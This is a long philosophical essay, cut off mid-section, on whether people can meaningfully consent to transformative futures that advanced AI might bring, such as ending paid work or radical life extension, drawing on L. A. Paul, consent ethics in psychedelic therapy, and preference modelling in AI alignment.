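# Consent and preference elicitation for futures people cannot imagine

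## What it means to agree to a future one cannot imagine

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want, whether by questions, choices, interviews or discussion. Pollsters, doctors and economists rely on it, and AI developers increasingly do too. It works best when people know the options. Advanced AI may bring outcomes that nobody has lived through, such as the end of paid work, much longer lives or altered minds, and people find it hard or impossible to imagine how good or bad these would be. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much weight an AI system, or the people who direct it, should give to what people say about such outcomes.

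Suppose a country holds a referendum on a proposal that AI systems take over all paid work and that the state guarantee everyone's income. Sixty percent vote yes.

No government has put this to a vote, but related, milder proposals are being discussed. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the advocacy group Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants people to own a share of the productivity AI generates, and that Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "Universal High Income". In *AI, the Future of Work*, Mureithi (2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, now thinks it deserves serious consideration.

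A vote count shows what people say about a life without paid work, but not whether their answer authorizes anyone to go ahead, or whether that life would be good for the people living it. In ordinary life too, a choice can be binding even when it is bad for the person who makes it. If a patient refuses an operation that would have helped, the surgeon may not operate. If a drunk gambler loses his life savings on one spin of the roulette wheel, the casino may keep the money.

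### What people say, and three kinds of preference

*What is Work For?* (Julian Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, is the closest thing to a poll on the referendum. A majority said they would leave their job if they could have their current salary as a guaranteed income. One fifth of workers said they would stay even if the guaranteed income were up to 120% of their salary. About a third valued their job for its own sake, nearly a quarter for its social side and 17% for the status, while just over a quarter worked mainly for the money.

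Each respondent in that majority was thinking about leaving one job in a society where other people still work, employers still exist, and a person who gets bored can apply for a job. The referendum would abolish that society, so their answers don't show that they would vote yes. Other surveys suggest opposition. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that 64% were worried about AI taking jobs. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, concludes from a poll of just over 2,000 Americans by the firm Blue Rose Research that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Someone could sincerely give all of these answers, since losing a job normally means losing the wage. But a government could probably get whichever answer it wanted by choosing the question.

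All of these are stated preferences, which are what a person says they want when asked. Economists have traditionally put more trust in revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices suggest they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal: an observer could infer from choices both what someone prefers and how strongly. For the referendum, there are few relevant choices to observe. Nobody has chosen to live in a modern country without paid work, and people who make the nearest choices, such as early retirement or a long unpaid leave, live among others who still have jobs.

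An idealized preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. It does not depend on what voters happen to know, but somebody has to estimate it. That is difficult for a country without paid work, because full information would include what it is like to live there, which no one knows.

### Whether a yes authorizes anything

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes the standard view that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Medical ethicists have worked out the conditions for valid consent in the most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, these are that the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information and agrees voluntarily.

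Capacity raises no special problem in the referendum, since the voters are ordinary adults. Whether their consent is voluntary depends on when the vote is held. Philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they consent, and voters in good times face no such threat. If the vote came after AI had wiped out most jobs, and the guaranteed income were the only relief on offer, it would be less clear that their consent was voluntary.

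Ethicists divide the information condition for consent into disclosure, which is telling people the relevant facts, and understanding, which is people grasping them. Only understanding fails here. The government could disclose everything it has, including budgets, forecasts and the results of pilot schemes, and voters could read all of it and still not know what it would be like to live in a country where no one needs to be anywhere on a Monday.

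*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Edward Jacobs, 2023) examines a medical case with the same structure. Patients who take psychedelic drugs in therapy often report an experience unlike any they have had before, followed by lasting changes in their values. Jacobs says informed consent has two functions: to authorize an act that would otherwise be a trespass, and to help patients choose what fits their own values. Jacobs argues that better consent procedures may be enough for authorization, but that patients still cannot choose in line with their values, because they do not know what the experience will be like or what they will value afterward. If the parallel holds, a government could get permission from a yes vote but learn very little about whether the change suits the people who voted for it.

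Medical practice suggests that ignorance this deep need not cancel the permission as well. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that ethicists accept consent to treatments with unknown side effects, provided the side effects are unknown only because the science is at an early stage. People join drug trials on those terms, but they have a right to leave at any point. A country that has closed its firms and let its skills lapse has nothing comparable to offer a citizen who changes their mind.

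People consent to an act under some description of it. Edward Jacobs points out that consent to a treatment described one way does not automatically carry over to the same treatment described another way. "Machines will do the work and you will keep your income" and "no one will ever again pay for anything you can do" might describe the same policy, yet a voter could accept the first and reject the second. Someone who had lived under the policy could say which description was closer to the truth, but no one will have done so before the vote.

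The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent observes that a patient's "No" to an intervention in the body often binds even when the patient lacks the information needed for a valid "Yes". This rule fits the referendum poorly. It would favour keeping paid work whenever voters are badly informed, but it protects one person's body from other people, whereas a national "No" keeps millions in jobs they may want to leave. A majority "Yes" also doesn't mean that the 40% who voted against have consented. A referendum gets its authority from a rule for making collective decisions, so it is better to use the conditions for valid medical consent to judge how good the vote was than to give each voter a veto.

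### Why a probability is not enough

Whether the change would be good for people looks like a problem for decision theory, the study of rational choice. Its standard tool is expected value. List the possible outcomes of an option, multiply the value *v* of each by its probability *p*, and add up:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates expected-value reasoning with a bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning. The bettor gains $105 if the team wins and loses $100 if it doesn't. The expected value of betting is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50 dollars. Not betting is worth 0, so a person who maximizes expected value bets.

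Now try the referendum, with invented numbers. Set the value of the present arrangement at 0. Say there is a 70% chance that the plan works as promised and a 30% chance that the income guarantee collapses. Voters put the collapse at −40, which they can do with some confidence, because many of them know what it is to lose an income. Write *v* for the value of a life in which the plan works. Then:

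EV = 0.7*v* + 0.3 × (−40) = 0.7*v* − 12

The plan scores 23 if *v* is 50 and −5 if *v* is 10. The country should vote yes if *v* is above about 17 and no if it is below, but the calculation does not show which is the case. Better forecasts do not help, because even if engineers could make success certain, the expected value would be *v*, which would still be unknown.

The maximin rule is more cautious: it selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With these numbers, it rules out the plan whatever *v* is, because the collapse is worse than the present. Without the risk of collapse, applying maximin would also require knowing whether *v* is above or below zero.

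The voter might know exactly which outcome is coming and still be unable to say what it is worth to them. The gambler faces ordinary uncertainty, because they know what $105 is worth to them but not which team will win.

One natural response is to treat *v* as one more uncertain quantity. If 50 and 10 are equally likely, the average is 30, which puts the plan at 9 and favors a yes. This works only if the guesses have some basis, such as reports from people who have lived through something similar, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences no such basis is adequate. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they could not have known without it and also changes their core preferences. The change in preferences makes *v* even harder to fill in. After twenty years without paid work, people may care about different things, and there would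 then be two candidates for *v*, one by the standards of the voters and one by the standards of the people they become.

### Why AI makes the question practical

These questions have become pressing partly because of how AI systems learn what to do. The field of AI alignment tries to make such systems act reliably in accordance with human values, which its dominant approach defines as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize this approach, break it into four theses. The first is that people act roughly so as to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, which a single numerical scale of utility or reward can represent. The second is that rational agents maximize expected utility. The third is that a system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system aligned with many people acts to satisfy their preferences added together.

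The approach is at work in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare candidate answers, an algorithm finds the reward function that best explains their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with a high reward. To get from choices to rewards, researchers usually assume that the probability *P* of a person choosing option *c* follows this rule:

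*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)])

Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the option's expected utility, the same kind of sum as before, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

If people in the referendum choose the country without paid work over the present one six times in ten, and *β* is 1, the rule assigns the new country a utility advantage of about 0.41, whether the voters had thought hard or had no idea. A modeller can treat their ignorance as noise and lower *β*, but the rule cannot represent a person who has no value to report. It assumes that preferences are complete, which is one of the faults Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find in reward functions. They would rather align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on.

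The comparisons used in training mostly concern chatbot answers, which are far removed from questions like the end of paid work. But AI systems increasingly act on users' behalf, and an assistant that helps someone plan a career, or a ministry plan a pension system, has to rely on some assumption about what people want from the coming decades. It may also influence what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with such systems and partly by being asked about them.

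AI companies also consult the public directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four chatbot responses, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings matched the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the mismatches to identify possible changes, adopting some and deferring or rejecting others. It conceded that participants had judged each case in isolation, and that better methods would give them more time to deliberate. Still, participants could read everything they were judging, which the referendum's voters cannot do.

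Consultations on AI's wider effects are larger. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that an AI conducted with Claude users in 159 countries. CSAIP, an American policy group, tested support for 79 economic policies in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), giving respondents arguments for and against. The group adds that the most popular policies may not be the best. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants to go beyond surveys and have a global citizens' assembly set the speed of development. AI companies have reason to seek outside authority for their decisions, since only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted them to decide how AI is developed and used.

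### Six views of what should decide

None of these exercises settles what to do with an answer about an unfamiliar outcome once someone has given it. There are six main views:

- Follow what people say now, since nobody else has a better claim to speak for them.
- Accept, with Paul, that no one can value such a future in advance, so that a choice about it has to rest on something other than a forecast of how good it will be.
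- Weigh the values of a person's earlier and later selves together, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes.
- Follow what people would want if they were fully informed and reasoned clearly, even where this differs from what they say.
- Ask people only after they have had balanced briefing, discussion with one another and a chance to question experts.
- Avoid the single leap, as the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advises for life's largest decisions, and move in small steps that people can undo.

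## The case for following what people say now

A doctor offers a healthy woman of sixty a new treatment that will probably let her live to 150. She turns it down. Drawing on years of her messages, her AI assistant predicts that she would be glad to have taken it. On the first of the six views, her answer decides what happens, and nobody may act on the prediction instead.

The simplest argument for following what people say now is that their lives are their own. Adults may generally run their lives as they choose, even badly, without having to convince anyone else that they have chosen well.

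Nobody else has an obviously better claim to decide, either. Nobody has lived to 150, so the doctor, the assistant and the company that built the assistant are guessing too, and the company may have something to sell. She may still be wrong, but they don't have the usual excuse for overruling a layperson, which is that an expert knows better.

The third, practical argument is that she can check whether the assistant did what she said, but not whether it did what she would want after ideal reflection. If the assistant's job were to follow those idealized wishes, its developer could defend almost any action as what she really wanted. The check is less reliable for a whole population because, as with the referendum on paid work, what people say depends a good deal on who writes the question.

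### A right to find out who one will become

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people's right to run their own lives, though limited, can be stronger when they don't know what they are getting into. In one of his examples, Adam is deciding whether to become a parent, and the question is when his brother Charlie may try to stop him. Akhlaghi counts force, coercion, manipulation and even rational persuasion as ways of interfering.

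Akhlaghi rejects three possible grounds for Charlie to step in: that parenthood would change Adam for the worse, that stopping him would be in his best interests, and that having a child would fail to maximize his expected utility. Each depends on something no one can know beforehand. Charlie felt joy when he held his own baby, but the same experience might bring Adam fear and resentment. Still, interference is not always wrong, since others may obviously stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like.

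Akhlaghi concludes that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how their life will go and who they will become. The right belongs to the person facing the choice now, so nobody has to work out what their later self would say. Others have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of making oneself. Adam can't control who he will be as a father, but he can be the one who chooses to find out. The right is stronger the more a choice is likely to change someone's core preferences, so it protects the choice to go to university far more than the choice to eat a first cheeseburger.

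This would limit how an AI assistant could advise people. Akhlaghi thinks persuasion can violate the right if it comes too early or too forcefully, or if the persuader talks as though they knew what the experience would be like for the other person. He accepts some advice that people ask for, such as factual information, according to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he finished the paper. So the assistant could show the woman trial data if she asked, but it should not assure her that she would love being 120.

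*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, a 2025 article in *Res Publica*, replies that Akhlaghi's account handles the problem of what people can know no better than its rivals do. One of Akhlaghi's cases suggests a reason to agree. He holds that a friend may stop someone from cutting off the lower half of their body out of curiosity, because the duty to protect friends from gratuitous harm outweighs the right. But calling it harm requires judging how it would turn out for that person, which, on his account, nobody can do. Someone who expects a 150-year life to be miserable could also call the treatment gratuitous harm. The right still puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and that burden is hard to meet when there is so little evidence about what a 150-year life would be like.

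Akhlaghi's right protects people who choose to change, but the woman chose not to. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) defends a right not to undergo transformative experiences. Like Akhlaghi, Silver bases this right on self-authorship, because people who decline affirm the choices they have already made. If both rights exist, they protect the woman's answer whether she says yes or no.

### Preferences with nothing much behind them

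Another worry is that her answer may be arbitrary, and that she might have said yes on another day. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that when people in experiments face the same two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. Economists have usually wanted to rely on "considered" preferences, which are coherent and survive experience and reflection. Sugden, himself an economist, argues that unconsidered preferences deserve respect too.

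He gives the example of going into a shop on a hot day and seeing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweet drinks, and he wavers, then buys one. He would have walked past if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is not a considered one, but on reflection he still values being able to act on it.

The harder case is someone whose changes of mind cost him money. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. When he is unhappy, he likes risk and values the ticket at more than £11. When he is happy, he values it at less than £9. If he buys in one mood and sells in the other, he loses £2. On a standard analysis, the way to protect him is to ban either the purchase or the resale. Sugden shows that however one weighs the two moods, one of these bans comes out better than leaving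 Joe free.

Sugden's alternative is to value opportunities instead of outcomes. Call the outcomes *x* (Joe never buys), *y* (he buys and sells, losing £2) and *z* (he buys and keeps the ticket). Joe ranks *x* above *y* in every mood, but how he ranks *z* against either of them depends on his mood. With later choices nested inside earlier ones, his three possible situations are:

- free to buy and to sell: {{*x*}, {*y*, *z*}}
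- free to buy but not to sell: {{*x*}, {*z*}}
- not free to buy: {{*x*}}

One set is at least as good as another if, for each option in the second, the first contains an option that is at least as good in every mood. By this rule {*y*, *z*} is better than {*z*}, because Joe prefers *y* to *z* when he is happy. Applying the rule again to the first choice puts full freedom at the top and the ban on buying at the bottom.

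*Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a 2015 critique of Sugden, objects that this standard is based on bad psychology because it assumes that people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint. Plenty of people deliberately lock their savings away. Sugden allows exceptions, such as laws that stop people making serious long-term decisions while drunk, but his formal rule gives no value to an opportunity to restrict one's own future choices.

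Joe stands to lose £2. The woman's decision is much larger, and a critic could say that unconsidered preferences shouldn't count in large decisions. Sugden's rule also makes it awkward to rely on her answer today. It ranks a reversible choice above the same choice made irreversible, so her answer next year deserves as much respect as her answer now. She can change a "no" for as long as the doctor's offer stands. A national vote to abolish paid work permanently would satisfy today's voters by taking away an option that other people, or those same voters, may later want.

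### Consent to psychedelic therapy

Doctors already act on answers to questions that patients cannot fully understand. Psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, is the best-studied case. Smith and Sisti (2020) note in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that consent to an ordinary antidepressant takes a few minutes, because patients mostly care about common or severe side effects. For psilocybin they recommend an "enhanced" process. Clinicians would tell patients that they may feel they are communicating with higher powers or have lost themselves, that they may become more spiritual even if they are not spiritual now, and that their families may come to see them as different. An atheist might otherwise assume that such things happen only to believers. Clinicians would also admit that they cannot say exactly what the experience is like, and ask whether patients would find any of these changes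 difficult.

Other proposals go further, such as the suggestion that patients could talk to people who have had the treatment. Psychiatric News (2024) lists quizzes to test what patients have understood and virtual reality to simulate the experience. It also reports that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum finds these suggestions sensible but only part of informed consent, since patients also need to know such things as how likely they are to respond and how long the benefit lasts. The clinic may not have much to tell them about that. *Aspirational autonomy and psychedelic-assisted therapy in advanced cancer* reports that a recent Cochrane review found only low-certainty evidence that psychedelics reduce anxiety and depression in patients with life-threatening illness.

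Patients can at least learn how often people's values change. Jacobs cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5% for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25% and 7%. But participants gave these ratings after they had changed, so they may have been judging their new values by those same values.

Jacobs's most telling example is a trial of psilocybin for smokers. They averaged 18 cigarettes a day, had tried to quit seven times, and wanted to stop badly enough to volunteer for an experimental drug. Those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study. They could not have learned from a leaflet beforehand what it would be like to care so little about the thing they came for. Jacobs thinks talking to former patients, like asking parents about parenthood,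 reduces the uncertainty without removing it. He would still require patients' permission but stop calling it informed consent, and suggests "reflective commitment", "decision" or "choice" instead.

Smith and Sisti are less troubled, because people marry, change jobs and move house without being able to imagine the result in full, and everyone accepts their consent. Jacobs answers that a doctor's relationship with a patient differs from a bride and groom's, because the patient is vulnerable, knows less and is owed a duty of care. In this respect, a company offering a radically longer life or an altered mind looks more like the doctor than the groom. It would know far more than its customers and would profit from their consent. Psilocybin also differs from most jobs and from ordinary psychotherapy because a single dose can bring about the change, so patients cannot try a little and then reconsider.

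In practice, clinics have safeguards besides the patient's consent. Smith and Sisti describe trials that screen out people at risk of psychosis and protocols that require therapists to work in pairs. By the time a patient agrees, other people have already decided that the treatment is reasonable to offer. This supports treating people's agreement as necessary but not sufficient, which is a weaker rule than doing whatever they say.

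### From one person to everyone

Even the weaker rule is hard to apply when the decision is collective. The woman can refuse her treatment without stopping her neighbour from having it, but she can't live in a country without paid work unless everyone else in that country does too.

Consent doesn't transfer between people. A surgeon may not operate on a man because his brother agreed to the operation, even if nine other relatives agree too. A vote to end paid work therefore sets Akhlaghi's right against Silver's. Those who vote yes want to find out who they would become, but they can do so only by imposing the change on people who would rather stay as they are. Akhlaghi's killing-spree case suggests that the right to self-discovery is somewhat weaker when exercising it harms others. However, losing a familiar way of life is a much smaller wrong than being killed, and some of those who vote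 no may benefit.

Requiring everyone's consent would avoid the conflict, but it would also prevent nearly every change. If each of a town's 1,000 voters independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The usual alternative is a majority vote, which the losers have reason to accept as fair even though they have not consented.

Individual choice doesn't fully solve the problem. The woman who refused the life-extending treatment would keep control of her body, but if most people took it, she would still live in a society of 130-year-olds, with their savings, jobs and votes.

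People not yet born would live longest with the results, but no one can ask them. It is also hard to work out what they would say, because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on who has children with whom and when. Ending paid work would change where people live, whom they meet and when they start families, so within a few generations almost no one alive would have existed otherwise. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that the decision made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that the present generation may leave them a world in which life is barely worth living.

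Some philosophers respond that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one. Others respond that a decision can violate the rights of people who exist only because of it. Both responses rely on a standard that doesn't come from anyone's stated preferences. Following what people say now gives future people only as much weight as present people choose to give them.

### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

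On 22 October 2025, a group including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want the ban to stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

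The second condition makes public agreement necessary even if scientists are satisfied about safety. The statement doesn't define this agreement, but in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), it seems to mean consent. The release criticizes companies for going ahead without "broad public consent", and executive director Anthony Aguirre complains that no developer has been asking humanity whether this is acceptable.

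Polling is the cheapest way to ask people what they want. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and describes most of them as not "bought in" to current development. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* argues for a global consensus on the ground that everyone would share the risks but not everyone would share the benefits. Poll respondents can also change their minds the next day, while a government that lifted a ban because 70% of people supported doing so could not reinstate it as easily if support fell to 40%.

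Governments could agree on the public's behalf. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a prohibition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those above 10²², and put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. If that council's approval counted as buy-in, Americans could vote out a government that gave it, but Chinese citizens could not, and Kenyans would have no seat at first. National referendums or a global citizens' assembly would ask people more directly, though an assembly would ask only a few of them.

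Critics dislike the statement's vagueness. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by a signatory, collects the main exchanges. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", and worried about the global body needed to enforce it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". That is a fair defence of calling for a prohibition, but a less convincing one of the condition for lifting it. If nobody can recognize when the condition is met, either the ban will last forever or whoever is in power can declare the condition satisfied. One reader of the post doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met it.

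Requiring public approval also gives companies a strong motive to produce that approval through advertising, which people are poorly placed to resist when they can't imagine the product. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls in the same post hearing colleagues there say that they needed to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or people would be angry and not let them build it. For approval to be worth having, someone other than the developers would at least need to fix the question, the threshold and the population in advance, and there would probably need to be a second vote some years later.

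### Whether refusing takes less information than accepting

Stated approval may not count as consent if people don't understand what they are approving. Defenders of stated preferences can reply that this objection applies only to approval, since a refusal can be binding on much less information, as it is in medicine. The superintelligence statement treats the two differently in this way, since the ban stays in place until the public agrees to lift it.

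Psychedelic therapy offers some support for following what people say now. Therapists sometimes hold a patient's hand during a frightening session, and Smith and Sisti ask what should happen when the patient changes their mind about touch under the drug. If the patient agreed to touch beforehand and now refuses it, the therapists must not touch them, even though the drug may have undermined their capacity to decide. If the patient refused beforehand and now asks for it, touch may be acceptable despite the same possible impairment, but a second therapist should ideally help judge whether it is.

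A patient's refusal is binding because it leaves her body alone, not because she knows more than a patient who accepts. The woman of sixty knows equally little about life at 140 whether she accepts the treatment or declines it. She needs as much information to refuse wisely as to accept wisely, because if that life would be wonderful, refusing is a terrible mistake, and she has no way of telling whether it would be.

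That explanation also shows that the reply works only if refusing leaves things roughly as they are. Jacobs points to medical choices in which every option is transformative, as when parents will either lose a child or raise one with a permanent disability. If AI is already eliminating jobs, voters cannot restore the old economy by rejecting a guaranteed income. A person whose present life is unbearable may also need to know little about an alternative to accept it. Someone with severe depression that no drug has relieved can reasonably try psilocybin on modest evidence, because they know what they are trying to escape.

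The reply is weaker still when people refuse on behalf of others. If a majority votes to ban the life-extending treatment, it interferes with the transformative choices of everyone who wanted it, and Akhlaghi says such interference needs a weighty justification. Superintelligence offers an obvious one, since one developer's choice could endanger people who never agreed to it. A ban is much harder to justify for a treatment that mainly affects the person who takes it. A ten-year ban would probably be permanent for a ninety-year-old who wants the treatment, even though supporters might call it cautious because a later vote can lift it.

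## The case that no one can value such a future in advance

The woman who turned down a life of 150 years could not tell what being 140 would be worth to her. L. A. Paul argues that thinking harder would not have helped, because nobody can know how good some experiences would be before having them. In her view, people therefore cannot rationally choose or refuse such experiences based on what they would be like.

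### Mary's room and the first child

The argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every scientific fact about colour from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to attack physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, needs only the more modest claim that Mary could not have known beforehand what seeing red is like.

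Because Mary doesn't know what red looks like, she doesn't know how she will react to it. It might delight or terrify her. Even if someone assured her that it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how much. So she can't work out whether leaving the room is worth it.

Paul thinks that a childless person who is wondering whether to have a baby is in the same position. Parents go through exhaustion, hormonal changes and an attachment to one particular child, and nothing earlier in their lives was like it. The argument runs as follows:

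1. Nobody can know what it is like to have their own child before they have one.
2. How good parenthood is for a person depends largely on what it is like for that person.
3. So a childless person cannot rationally put a value on being a parent, even roughly.
4. To choose by expected value, a person needs at least a rough value for each important outcome.
5. So a childless person cannot rationally decide by asking what being a parent would be like.

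The conclusion applies equally to people who decide not to have children because they think they would hate being parents. They may be right, but Paul says a lucky guess does not make the choice rational.

Maximin doesn't help, and neither does maximax, which chooses the option with the best possible outcome. Paul imagines a visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. The visitor could list "Vegemite is delicious" and "Vegemite is disgusting" as the two possibilities, but still wouldn't know how delicious or disgusting it would be.

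Prospective parents do know some things, such as that babies cost money and wake people up at night. Paul replies that the unknown part may outweigh all of this. Suppose the lost sleep and money are worth −30, and the rest of parenthood could be worth anything from −100 to +100. The total then lies between −130 and +70, and prospective parents can't find out whether it is above zero by estimating the lost sleep more exactly.

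Paul criticizes the modern advice to decide whether to have children by picturing each future, consulting one's feelings and picking the better one. She doesn't argue that having children is wrong or always irrational. People once had them because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and someone who decides on such grounds doesn't need to know what parenthood feels like. Surveys about life after paid work rely on much the same method as that advice.

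### A chooser who will not stay the same

Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have already accepted and say they love it. Even your neighbour, a vegetarian Buddhist who was bitten against her will, is now delighted. You can't know what being a vampire is like, just as Mary can't know what seeing red is like before she sees it. Even if you could know, there would be another difficulty, because the bite itself may have caused your neighbour's delight.

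*Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) compares becoming a vampire to having a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had a lobotomy seems content, that is no reason to have one. Similarly, happy vampires show that vampires enjoy being vampires, but you are not one yet, and you may not care what you would enjoy if you became one. Parenthood can work the same way, if having a child is what makes someone prefer being a parent.

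Harman (2015), one of Paul's critics, makes a similar point about being glad afterwards. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* describes a fourteen-year-old who reasons that if she has a baby now she will love it and be glad she had it, so she should have it now. Her prediction may well be true, and her future gladness would be reasonable, but her conclusion is still a bad one. A mother who loves her child can reasonably be glad that the child exists, even if her life would have gone better otherwise, but the girl does not yet have a child to love. By contrast, "I'll be glad I studied" is a good reason to study for an exam, because the student cares about the result both before and after.

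This weakens the AI assistant's case for the life-extending treatment. The prediction that the woman would be glad is poor evidence that she should want the treatment at sixty if her reason would be people she met at 110, but much better evidence if it would be having more time for things she already loves. Harman therefore recommends asking people why they are glad. A parent who can say what they gained, what they gave up and how the alternative might have gone gives better evidence than one who says only that they can't imagine life without their daughter.

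### How much people know already

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Before Harman had a child, she had sometimes felt almost parental toward her sister, who is seven years younger, and had watched a close friend raise a baby. Having her own child felt much as she had imagined. Beforehand, she did not know whether she would have an easy pregnancy or postpartum depression, but she had a fair idea of what each would be like.

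Krishnamurthy's *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child* puts Mary in a pink room instead of a black-and-white one. Pink is a reddish colour, so this Mary knows something about red before she sees it, and if she enjoys pink she has some reason to expect to enjoy red. Most people have looked after, played with and been angry at a child, so they too know something about being a parent before they become one. Decision theory requires only estimates, which take much less than full knowledge.

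Sharadin (2015) argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* that if the unknown part of parenthood really does outweigh everything else, a prospective parent only needs to know whether that part is good or bad. People can often predict this from facts about the experience and the person having it. Vegemite is very salty, and "supertasters", who have unusually many and sensitive taste buds, tend to dislike strong flavours. A supertaster can therefore expect to dislike Vegemite without knowing what it tastes like. Sharadin thinks changes in character are often predictable too. For example, a selfish person who adopts a puppy may become less selfish but will not become a saint.

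Paul answers that experience with other people's children is not similar enough, because a babysitter doesn't go through the bodily changes or form the attachment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies to Harman that Harman may have had the transforming experience earlier, with her sister, in which case having her own child did not transform her. This reply is consistent, but it makes the argument much harder to apply, because whether an outcome is beyond someone's present knowledge depends on their past, and nobody can settle that by naming the outcome.

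Krishnamurthy adds that if small differences prevented prediction, nobody could rationally choose chocolate ice cream, since nobody has eaten it on this day in this mood. Paul needs some point at which a difference becomes too big. That point probably differs across the unfamiliar outcomes that AI might bring. A retired teacher knows a good deal about days without paid work, though not about a society where no one has any. Someone offered a new sense, or a mind that no longer feels boredom, may be much closer to Mary in her original room.

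Other critics blame a lack of imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Kind holds that imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting, but only in degree, so a person with a good enough imagination could scale up from one to the other. Nomy Arpaly thinks that most people's imaginations are bad. Anyone could work out that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but few have ever considered it. People also trust their imaginations too much, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of depression.

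Paul accepts that people can train their imaginations, but thinks they eventually hit an "epistemic wall". For example, someone who has watched a graphic film about Vietnam should not tell a veteran that they know what it was like to fight there. Kind and Arpaly may be right that the wall is not absolute. But this matters less in practice, because a voter who could in principle imagine a country without paid work still can't reliably say how much they would value it if they have overlooked most of what would matter about it. If the problem is overlooked details, though, a good list of them would help, and an AI system could write one.

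### The mystery closet

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that Mary can't know what a new experience is like, but argue that she can still estimate how good it would be. In their example, Mary reads a flyer for a funfair with an attraction called the "Mystery Closet", which gives customers an experience that almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued the experience, and entry is free, so Mary should obviously go in.

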